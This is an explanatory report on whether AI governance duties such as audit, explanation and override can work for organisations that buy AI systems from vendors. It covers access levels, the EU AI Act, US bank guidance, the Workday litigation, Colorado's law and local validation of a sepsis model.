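# Whether AI governance rules can work for AI systems bought from a vendor

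## What a buyer of an AI system can see and change

AI governance is the body of laws, standards and internal policies that hold organisations accountable for the AI systems they use. The rules differ by country and industry, but many of their requirements amount to a few duties. An organisation must audit its system for errors and discrimination, explain the system's decisions to the people they affect, and make sure someone can override the system by disregarding, reversing or halting what it recommends or does. An organisation that built its own system can at least attempt all of this, because it has the code, the data and the engineers.

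Most organisations bought or rented their AI system from a vendor, the organisation that develops or supplies it, rather than building it themselves. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, calls the party with the developer's duties the "provider" and the buyer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, the "deployer". A buyer usually cannot inspect the model's inner workings, look through the data it was trained on or decide when it changes. Whether rules written as if the organisation had built its system can work for a buyer depends on how much each duty requires the buyer to see and change, and therefore on what exactly it bought.

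Figures on how much AI organisations buy are incomplete. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that contractors were involved in 72% of the AI uses that US federal agencies had fully deployed by 2025. That share covers only the uses for which agencies reported the origin, fewer than half of some 3,600 in all. It also includes contractors who write custom software, who may hand over far more to the buyer than sellers of finished products do. In hiring, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reports that over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, used a single vendor, HireVue, as of May 2023.

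### Five ways to acquire a system

A packaged application is a complete product for one job, such as screening job applicants or reading medical scans. Often the buyer never installs it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies. It reports in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that most of the contracts were for services, commonly software that the vendor runs and the agency reaches over a network. Officials had reasons to like buying services, because AI needs continual checking and the people in charge of some of the most sophisticated systems told GAO that the vendor's service affected results more than the algorithm's quality did. But when the vendor runs the software, the buyer has nothing on its own premises to inspect.

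Organisations also get AI inside software they buy for other purposes. The General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, acquired a program for tracking building and equipment maintenance, and the vendor had added a chatbot to it without any stated requirement for one. A contract for maintenance software may well have no terms about AI. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of vendor-run systems that flag struggling students, lists several ways AI features enter public institutions without review, including subscriptions, charitable donations and purchases too small to trigger oversight.

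A buyer with programmers can instead rent a hosted model and build its own application around it. The application sends requests to the model, which runs on the vendor's computers, and receives the answers. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) points out that the vendor keeps control of the model and that smaller customers, at least, get standard-form contracts. The buyer can choose when to switch models, within limits, but cannot keep an old one indefinitely. Microsoft lets customers of its hosted models stay on a chosen version until its retirement date. The application then either moves to a newer version or stops working, depending on a policy the customer chose beforehand. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model early, with shorter notice, if it has security or compliance problems. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises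 at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail.

A buyer can see and change less when it buys a score from a bureau. A lender sends a credit bureau enough detail to identify an applicant and gets back a number, usually with a few standard reasons. The bureau also supplies the credit history used to calculate the score, so the lender cannot vary the input to see how the score changes.

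The buyer has most control when a developer lets it download a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The buyer can then run the model on its own machines, record whatever it likes and replace the model when it chooses. The developer usually doesn't share the training data, however. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors, too, may see weights and source code but typically not the data.

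A contract can shift almost any entry in the table below, which gives the usual position.

| | Packaged application | Feature inside existing software | Hosted model reached through an interface | Score bought from a bureau | Model on the buyer's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | Buyer supplies the cases; vendor decides what counts | Vendor's software draws on data the buyer keeps in it | Buyer | Bureau, apart from the details that identify the person | Buyer |
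| **Settings** | Buyer, within the vendor's menu | Often only on or off | Buyer writes instructions; vendor may add its own | Buyer sets only its own cut-off | Buyer |
| **Outputs** | Vendor decides what to show; buyer decides how to use it | Vendor decides what to show; buyer decides how to use it | Buyer receives the answer, after any vendor filters | Bureau decides what to report; buyer decides how to use it | Buyer |
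| **Logs** | Vendor; buyer sees what the product exports | Vendor; buyer may see none | Buyer can record requests and answers; vendor holds the rest | Bureau; buyer can keep the scores | Buyer |
| **Documentation** | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Bureau | Model's developer |
| **Model weights** | Vendor or its supplier | Vendor or its supplier | Vendor or its supplier | Bureau or the firm that built the score | Buyer holds a copy |
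| **Updates** | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor sets the retirement date; buyer may choose when to move before it | Bureau | Buyer |

*AI Lifecycle Transfer of Governance & Risk Control from Seller to Buyer*, a comment submitted to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides control by lifecycle stage. The seller fully controls training data, algorithms, testing and updates, the buyer fully controls deployment, input data, monitoring and use, and the contract links the two. This division is about right for software that the buyer installs, but it fits a hosted product badly, because the vendor keeps running the system after the sale and the buyer monitors it through whatever screens and exports the vendor provides. According to the comment, a buyer may ask about the training data before signing but has limited ability to check the answer.

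### The suppliers behind the vendor

The vendor named in the contract is often one supplier among several. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls an organisation upstream of another if it provides something the other needs for its AI work, and calls the recipient downstream. Chip makers are far upstream, followed by cloud companies, firms that collect and label data, developers of large general-purpose models, application makers, and finally the organisations and people who use the result. Starting from 36 model developers, Cen and her colleagues searched public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026 and found links among about 9,700 organisations. The map omits private deals, so a buyer could not rely on it to trace everyone behind a particular product.

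Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit on how far along the supply chain any one party can see. They mention exam-monitoring software, sold to universities, that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition service. If such a service performs poorly on some groups' faces, so will the software built on it, and the university may notice only when the results look odd.

With language models, the part hidden from the buyer can be as small as a paragraph of text. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before anything the user types. The model's developer may write one and the application maker may add another, and each typically sees only its own. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models the same demographic information for 50 groups, once in the system prompt and once in the user's message. All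 six described the groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt. The placement could also change how the models ranked people for scarce resources.

Warnings about such faults do not reliably reach the buyer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a supplier may keep what it knows confidential or may not know that it has created a risk, and that some risks arise only when the parts work together. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, give the example of a résumé parser, a program that turns a CV into data fields. The parser may show no bias by itself but still contribute to discrimination when combined with a certain ranking algorithm and cut-off. The buyer often sets the cut-off, so a buyer can help cause a problem that it has no means of seeing.

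Vendors also lack information. In the student-warning systems that *Fairness Theatre* examines, the vendor knows the features, the training data and what the model optimises for, while the college knows its students and how much advising it can offer them. The purchase contract prevents each side from using the other's knowledge in its decisions.

### Levels of access

People who audit AI systems sort these positions by what a party can reach. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define four kinds of access:

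- **Black-box access** means being able to send a system inputs of one's own design and study the outputs, and nothing more.
- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the inner workings, for instance the probability the model gave to each word it might have produced.
- **White-box access** is full access to the model: its weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output), and the ability to train it further.
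- **Outside-the-box access** is access to information about how the vendor built, tested and deployed the system, such as documents, code, training data and internal test results. A party can have it without being able to touch the model.

"Grey-box" has a second meaning that fits buyers better. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a paper on investigating AI systems after something has gone wrong, uses the term to mean having everything around the model but not the model itself: the logs, the prompts, the store of documents the system consults, and the record of actions it took. The paper's standard case is a company that deploys another company's model, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider the most common position in practice.

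A buyer that rents a hosted model and builds the rest has black-box access to the model, meaning it can submit inputs and see the outputs. A buyer that runs a downloaded model has white-box access, so it can also inspect the model's internals, but it often has little outside-the-box information, such as records of how the model was trained. The buyer of a packaged application may not have even black-box access, if the product scores only real cases and doesn't let the buyer submit invented ones. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have.

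### An employer and its ranking tool

Suppose an employer licenses a hosted tool that ranks job applicants. The tool gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100 and a one-line reason, such as "limited experience in similar roles". The employer sets the minimum score for an interview. It does not have the model's weights or training data, and it does not know whether the vendor trained the model or rents it from someone else. The vendor has not promised any notice before an update.

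A real product that comes close to this is Dayforce's personnel software, which has a feature that gives outside applicants a letter grade. According to Dayforce's *Configure Candidate Grading*, the employer switches the feature on and starts a one-time learning run over its past recruiting records. The employer cannot change the factors behind the grade. Dayforce's *How Candidate Grades Are Determined* (2025) defends this restriction as a way to keep evaluations consistent and less biased. The scoring then adjusts to what recruiters do, typically once they have moved 20 applicants for a job opening forward and declined 20 before interview. Recruiters therefore change the system through their ordinary work but cannot control how it changes. They do see more than the employer in the example. Dayforce's *View Candidate Grades* (2025) describes a report card for each candidate and an option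 to assign a different grade. The software shows no grade for applicants who live in New York City because of the city's legal requirements.

Workday's *Concept: HiredScore Grades* (2023) describes grades from A to D that show how well a résumé matches the job description. Recruiters can filter by grade, though the guide says a C or D candidate might still be a great fit. Other tools hide such gradations. For example, the vendor pymetrics scored applicants on how they played a set of games, then turned each score into "recommend" or "do not recommend". *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* found that pymetrics recommended an average of 58.2% of applicants for a position, and that employers were likely to reject the others without considering them.

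### What audit, explanation and override assume

Older US discrimination law, as Sharma and Molamohammadi read it, assumes that the employer controls all of hiring and so can correct any discriminatory result it is responsible for. Legislators have since begun to divide duties between vendor and buyer, but the underlying assumption has lasted. Most proposed rules for algorithms suppose that somebody can control the system's inputs, structure or outputs, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, in its review of the paper by Cobbe and her co-authors.

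Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, goes further and argues that more regulation may leave organisations with less control, as they add committees and reports while the working decisions pass to vendors. This hypothesis has no data behind it yet. Buyers can clearly be responsible for systems they do not control, but that does not show that regulation took the control away, since they may have given it up when they chose to buy.

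The assumption differs for each duty. Auditing requires someone who can choose the test cases, run them through the version that makes the real decisions and compare the results across groups. The employer in the example starts with the scores of the people who applied, from whichever version was running that day. Explaining a result requires the organisation to know why the system gave it. The employer has the vendor's one-line reason and cannot tell from the screen whether that reason describes the calculation. Overriding the tool requires a person who knows enough to disagree with it and a control that works. The employer can interview someone below the cut-off or stop using the tool, but if it thinks the tool unfairly marks people down for a career break, it has no setting to change that.

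## Working out which legal duties fall on the buyer

An employer that cannot change how its AI tool treats a career break may or may not be breaking a rule, depending on how legislators and regulators have divided responsibility between vendor and buyer. Some leave the whole duty with the buyer, however little of the system it can inspect. Others limit the buyer's duties to the parts of the system it controls, or place the main duties on the vendor. Actual laws combine these approaches.

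### The buyer keeps the whole duty

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold, and they buy many of those models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, SR 11-7, on the harm a bank can suffer when a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The Federal Reserve's cover letter called the guiding principle "effective challenge", which means that objective, informed people analyse a model critically and can get it changed. This takes incentives, competence and influence. A bank can hire competent reviewers and reward them for finding faults, but they can influence only how the bank uses a model it bought, because the vendor decides whether to change the model itself.

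The regulators did not exempt purchased models. They told banks that could not see a vendor's code to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing an input and recording how far the output moves) and benchmarking (comparing the output with another model's). A buyer with black-box access can do both, but a lender that buys scores from a credit bureau can only benchmark. It could buy a second bureau's scores for the same applicants, but where the two scores disagreed, it would not know which to trust until the loans were repaid or defaulted. RiskSpan's *validating vendor models* quotes a passage in which the regulators also asked banks for contingency plans in case a vendor's model became unavailable or the vendor could no longer support it.

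*Model Risk Management* (2025), an OCC bulletin for banks with up to $30 billion in assets, says that even small, less complex banks had tried to comply by carrying out full validations every year or setting up in-house modelling teams to cope with possible disruptions to third-party models, whether or not their risks justified it. The OCC gave no count of these banks and was arguing for lighter supervision at the time, so this is weak evidence of how common the practice was. It does show that the design of the rules can lead a bank to keep a modelling team in case its purchased models fail, which gives up much of the saving it bought them for.

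On 17 April 2026 the two regulators, joined by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced the 2011 text with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, or SR 26-2. They again acknowledged that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methodology, but said the principles of model risk management "remain applicable". They describe sound practice as including understanding a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and comparing its outputs with what happened. But the new guidance drops most of the instructions for applying the principles to systems that banks cannot inspect. Its section on vendor products no longer explains what a bank should do without the code, and no longer mentions a plan for losing the vendor. The guidance mentions benchmarking only in its general advice on validation, as a practical alternative where a model's theory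 is hard to assess.

US bank regulators say their new guidance on model risk management sets no enforceable standards. They will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they may still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because the regulators consider both new and changing fast. A bank must work out suitable controls for these systems from its own risk practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the change, said the agencies planned to ask banks and others for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

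If the employer with the ranking tool were a large bank, it might not be able to tell whether the guidance covered its tool, because it does not know what kind of model its vendor uses. The guidance would cover a conventional statistical model that turns applications into scores, but not a generative model that reads CVs and outputs a number.

Bank guidance doesn't cover ordinary employers, but US discrimination law puts them in a similar position by holding them responsible for their hiring, whoever built the software. An employer can check whether the high-scoring people it hired turned out well, and it can keep a way of shortlisting without the tool, but it cannot study the tool's design or development data. The argument for still giving the employer the whole duty is that it chose the product and could have refused one it was unable to check. If enough buyers refused, vendors would have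 to disclose more. It is reasonable to expect a large bank to refuse, but that is a lot to expect of a small firm that gets the vendor's standard contract and no chance to negotiate.

### The buyer answers for what it controls

The EU AI Act is less demanding. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring and credit scoring, so the employer's ranking tool would count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 26*, a page of its online edition of the Act, sets out the buyer's duties.

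Two of those duties apply only "to the extent" that the buyer controls the data or logs involved. The buyer must make sure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, and it must keep the logs that the system generates automatically for at least six months. The employer writes the job description and perhaps the application form, so it would be responsible for those, but the vendor decides what in a CV counts towards the score. The employer would also have to keep any logs it holds itself, but not the records on the vendor's computers.

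The remaining duties have no such limit, but the buyer can also meet most of them without technical access. The buyer must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. (Article 14 covers what the vendor must build so that those people can intervene.) An employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers about the system before using it at the workplace, and must tell applicants that the system will help decide about them. A public authority must register, and may not use a system that it finds missing from the EU's database. Every buyer must cooperate with the authorities when they take action over the system. The employer in the example could meet all of these duties that apply to it.

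Monitoring is harder. The Act requires the buyer to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the vendor writes. If those instructions do not include comparing scores between men and women, this duty probably does not require it. The buyer must also suspend the system, and inform the vendor and the authorities, once it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to people's health, safety or rights. The employer can stop using its tool, but it is less likely to find a reason to, since it sees only a number and one line of text for each applicant. If recruiters did notice that people returning from parental leave kept scoring badly, the employer might have to suspend a tool whose fault it could neither diagnose nor correct. The Act treats banks and other financial institutions as meeting the monitoring duty if they comply with the governance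 rules in EU financial law.

Because the Act ties duties to control, a buyer that insists on getting the logs takes on a duty to keep them, which it would avoid by leaving them with the vendor. The same goes for input data. This gives a cautious lawyer a small reason to recommend the product whose logs and input data the buyer controls least. The reason is small because the Act expressly preserves the buyer's other obligations under EU and national law, so an employer that avoids a log-keeping duty still has to obey discrimination and data protection law.

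### The vendor has the duties, unless the buyer takes them over

The Act can require little of the deployer because it assigns the developer's duties to the provider, here the vendor. The vendor must write the technical documentation and take the system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. This suits a buyer that lacks the access to do this work, since the vendor can do it, as long as the buyer does not become a provider itself.

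The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways in which a deployer becomes a provider, with all of a provider's obligations. The deployer can put its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, substantially modify such a system, or change the intended purpose of a system that is not high-risk, such as a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

An organisation could change an AI system's purpose to a high-risk one without noticing. An employer that sets a cut-off score in a product sold for ranking applicants remains a deployer. If it cancels that product, subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot, and has an employee instruct the chatbot to score CVs out of 100, it has probably made this change. The employer would then be the provider of a hiring system, and would have to document and assess a model it has never seen.

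The Act obliges the original provider to help in such cases, and an amendment of July 2026 specified how. The original provider must give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". The amendment does not specify how much access is enough. A test account might be sufficient, or the new provider might need far more. Either way, the article leaves trade secrets and intellectual property protected.

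The original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot can write that into its terms of use. An employer that turned the chatbot into a high-risk system anyway would have a provider's duties but no right to the company's help in meeting them.

A buyer that does not become a provider has no right to technical access under Article 25, which gives that right only to new providers. Another paragraph of the article requires the vendor of a high-risk system and the firms that supply it with models, tools or components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, but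 the buyer is not a party to them. Instead, the Act gives the buyer the vendor's instructions and related information, which the buyer must also use for any data protection impact assessment it has to carry out. Affected people have a separate right to an explanation of some decisions, and the buyer may need the vendor's help to provide it.

This makes some sense, because whoever has to assess a system's compliance needs access to it. But ordinary buyers also have duties, to monitor the system and suspend its use if necessary, and the legislators gave them no matching right of access. An employer could gain more access to the ranking tool by putting its own trademark on it, but it would then take on every obligation the vendor had.

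None of this applies to hiring tools yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending law, postponed the high-risk duties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new dates are:

- **2 December 2027**, instead of 2 August 2026, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, listed in Annex I.
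- **2 August 2030** as the date by which providers and deployers must comply where a system is intended for public authorities.

The Annex III duties do not apply to a system that is on the EU market before 2 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards. The employer's tool may well be on sale by then. If so, whether the employer ever has duties under Article 26 would depend on how much the vendor changes the tool after that date, and the vendor has not promised to tell the employer about updates.

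### Suing the vendor in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's split between provider and deployer. Federal discrimination law was written about employers, and the leading attempt to extend it to a vendor is *Mobley v. Workday*. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected for all of them, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

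Federal employment statutes cover an employer's "agent" as well as the employer, and Mobley argued that Workday was one. Judge Rita Lin allowed that argument to go forward in July 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, in which a practice falls more heavily on a protected group regardless of intent. Lin read the complaint as alleging that Workday's software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, not just applying the employers' criteria by rote.

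Under ordinary agency law the principal controls the agent, which is a problem for this theory because an employer that cannot inspect a vendor's scoring rules seems to control very little. The vendor can then argue that it is an independent contractor, outside the statute. Chang answers that the legal test is whether the principal has a right of control, and that a principal keeps this right even if it seldom uses it. An employer can end the contract, switch off or reconfigure features, audit the outputs and overrule individual results. Chang thinks this is enough, and that the line should fall between vendors whose software influences the decision and those that merely supply a tool, such as a database with no scoring.

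Workday draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. It told HR Dive that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control. Both sides describe a buyer that controls whom it hires but not how the software scores people. The case will partly decide which kind of control matters for liability.

The lawsuit against Workday has grown much larger since 2024. In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group claim of age discrimination, and Workday has disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June 2026 she let claims under California's employment law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California. HR Dive reports that she dismissed other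 claims, including one disparate-impact claim based on race.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the latest filings, of 10 November 2026. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday wants the court to break up the group. It argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of them. Customers switch the features on themselves, and Workday says that 112 of the employers in question had enabled one while nearly 500 had not. It says the plaintiffs reported the same rejections and silences from both groups. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over does not contain applicants' ages. These are one party's arguments, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

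A vendor can face trial as an employer's agent, at least in one federal district court, but no court has held this vendor liable. The theory has also lost federal support. The federal agency for employment discrimination withdrew its guidance on AI hiring in January 2025, and three months later a presidential order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Chang argues that the theory survives because it comes from the statute's wording and long-established agency law. A second suit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, challenges another vendor's profiling of applicants, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*.

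If Mobley wins, the employer in the example would still be liable for its own hiring, but its vendor could be sued too, because the vendor scores applicants and so looks more like Workday than like a database company. The law firm expects disputes over which party must reimburse the other.

The litigation has not forced Workday to disclose its own bias tests either. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make the company hand over its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. The ruling concerned disclosure to opponents in a lawsuit, and a vendor can still choose to show such tests to customers. But sharing privileged material with outsiders can forfeit the privilege, so a vendor has good reason to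 show customers something else.

### Colorado divides the duties

Colorado has gone further than the federal courts by writing the division into a statute. Its AI Act of 2024 would have given organisations an affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and required impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026), but the legislature replaced it with a milder law before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

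Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology whose output "materially influences" an important decision about a person, in areas such as employment, lending and housing. A score that determines who gets an interview would clearly count. The vendor must give the buyer the system's intended uses, known harmful uses and known limitations, the categories of training data as far as the vendor knows them, and instructions for use, monitoring and human review. The vendor must also notify the buyer of material updates within a reasonable time, and supply whatever the buyer reasonably needs to inform the people affected or tell the buyer that it is withholding something.

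The employer's duties as the buyer depend partly on the information the vendor supplies. The employer must announce that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it must describe in plain language the decision and the tool's part in it. It must also offer a way to request more details, including the tool's name and version, its developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data involved. It must provide these details only "to the extent" that the vendor has supplied the necessary information. A rejected applicant can ask for a human to reconsider the decision, so far as that is commercially reasonable.

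This fits a buyer without access far better than the 2024 law would have, because the legislature dropped the duties that such a buyer would have found hardest. It did not move them to the vendor, whose listed duties don't include testing for discrimination or sharing the results of any tests it runs. The vendor must disclose the limitations it knows about, so one that has never tested its tool on older applicants has little to disclose about how it performs for them.

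The vendor's own supplier may have no duties. A company does not count as a developer if its component goes into a hiring tool without its actual knowledge. If the vendor rents a general-purpose model from a company that doesn't know about the tool, the employer has to get all its information about that model through the vendor.

California's new rules on automated decisions start on the same day and depend mostly on how the buyer uses the system. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only where a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement means a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, weighs it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. An employer whose recruiters do this for every applicant falls outside the California rules, but would still come under Colorado's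 law if the score made a real difference to the result.

Enforcement in Colorado will be lenient at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and a business normally gets 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that such a statement is not binding.

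Complying with the new law is no defence to a discrimination claim, and neither is having used an automated system. The statute confirms that applicants can bring these claims against both the vendor and the buyer under Colorado's existing discrimination law, and that fault is divided according to how far each was to blame. The vendor is liable only if the buyer used the product as intended, or as the vendor had marketed, configured or contracted for it. Contract terms that would make one party pay for the other's discrimination are generally void, so a vendor usually cannot use its standard contract to pass its share of liability to the buyer.

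To benefit from this, the employer has to show that the scoring was at fault, rather than its own cut-off or its recruiters' choices. Its own records show the cut-off and the choices, but the evidence about the scoring is mostly on the vendor's computers. The employer's best chance of producing such evidence itself is to test the tool on its own applicants.

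## Testing a purchased system on the buyer's own cases

A buyer that cannot inspect a system can still validate it locally, by testing whether it performs well enough on the buyer's own cases and for the buyer's own purpose. In principle, this requires only the system's outputs, a record of what later happened to the people concerned, and some statistics. Hospitals have published many such tests, and their experience with one widely used product shows why a buyer should not rely on the vendor's figures or another buyer's.

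### One sepsis model at several hospitals

Epic Systems sells patient-record software to many US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent test in 2021, *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model*. They measured how well the model's scores predicted sepsis across about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

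Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the model's AUROC at Michigan was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis.

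Other hospitals got different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 for the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that Epic's results differed from the hospitals' partly because the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who gives antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model with that input can do well in a test without giving the doctor any new information.

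The first version applied the same fixed weights everywhere, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In 2022 Epic released a second version that can learn from each hospital's own past records. Wong, Currey and their co-authors tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four large health systems, and it beat the old version at all four. Their results for the new version were:

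| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Epic's own figures for this version, 0.83 to 0.86, roughly predicted the hospitals' results. The model did worse at Michigan and Oregon, whose data came only from specialist referral centres with more complicated patients. All four health systems had first trained the model on their own records, so the study doesn't show how it performs at a hospital that skips this step. By Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

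### Running the test

The researchers needed the model's scores and the patients' records, not the model's internals. The employer with the ranking tool could follow much the same procedure.

The employer should begin by writing down what the tool is for and what would count as success. For example, it might want to choose whom to interview for supervisor jobs, and count a hire as a success if the person is still there after a year with a satisfactory review. Doing this first stops the employer from later picking whichever measure makes the tool look best. The choice of measure can greatly change the result. The sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and at Emory its AUROC was 0.90 when the researchers counted each patient's visit or stay once, but 0.76 when they counted every score separately. The first figure is more useful to a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch,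 and the second to one that wants to be able to rely on each alert.

The employer then collects past applications whose outcomes it knows. Each file should contain only what recruiters had at the time, because a CV updated after the applicant was hired can reveal the outcome. The tool also should not have been trained on these files. Testing Dayforce's grading feature on the recruiting records it learned from, for example, would make it look more accurate than it is. The employer can keep some records out of training or use applications from people who applied later.

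The employer can run the tool silently on new applicants, scoring everyone while recruiters decide as before without seeing the scores. If recruiters saw the scores, they might give high scorers easier interviews or better assignments, and the tool would seem to have predicted successes that it helped cause. Wong and colleagues faced a similar problem with the new sepsis model, which was already sending alerts at all four health systems. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture, which the researchers used to decide who had sepsis. They could run the old model silently, but not the new one, because the hospitals depended on its alerts. They were somewhat reassured that recorded sepsis rates had not changed significantly since the switch.

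Once the outcomes are known, the employer can measure accuracy. The AUROC summarises how well the tool ranks people, but the employer also needs to know what share of the good candidates score above a particular cut-off, and what share of the people above it turn out to be good.

The employer should also check calibration, which is whether a score means what it appears to mean. If a vendor presents 70 as a 70% chance of success, about 70 of every 100 people with that score should succeed. The vendor in the example has not said what its scores mean, so the employer would sort applicants into score bands, such as 50 to 59 and 60 to 69, and see whether the success rate rises from one band to the next.

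A tool can work well on average but badly for one group, so the employer should repeat the measurements for men and women, older and younger applicants, and so on. The most useful comparison is usually the share of good candidates in each group whom the tool puts below the cut-off. Wong and colleagues compared the sepsis model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found that it varied with how common sepsis was in each group, with no major departures from that pattern to suggest that one group was getting worse predictions.

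If the product accepts invented applicants, the employer can also vary one input at a time, the sensitivity analysis that US regulators once recommended to banks. It should first submit the same CV several times to see how much the score varies when nothing changes. Then it can test the career break by keeping a two-year gap and changing only the explanation, for example from parental leave to study or to no explanation. This is cleaner than filling the gap with work, which would add two years of experience as well as removing the break. The employer would repeat the test across a few hundred CVs, because the effect may depend on what else they contain. A consistent drop in score would show that the tool penalises the explanation, but not why. Tests like this find only the faults that somebody thought to look for, which is one reason auditors ask for deeper access.

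These numbers mean little without a comparison. The employer might rank the same applicants by years in a similar job, or see how its recruiters' choices turned out. If the tool does no better, the employer is paying for very little. The obvious comparison for the sepsis model is with doctors. Wong and colleagues reran their analysis using only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases the model caught, its typical lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

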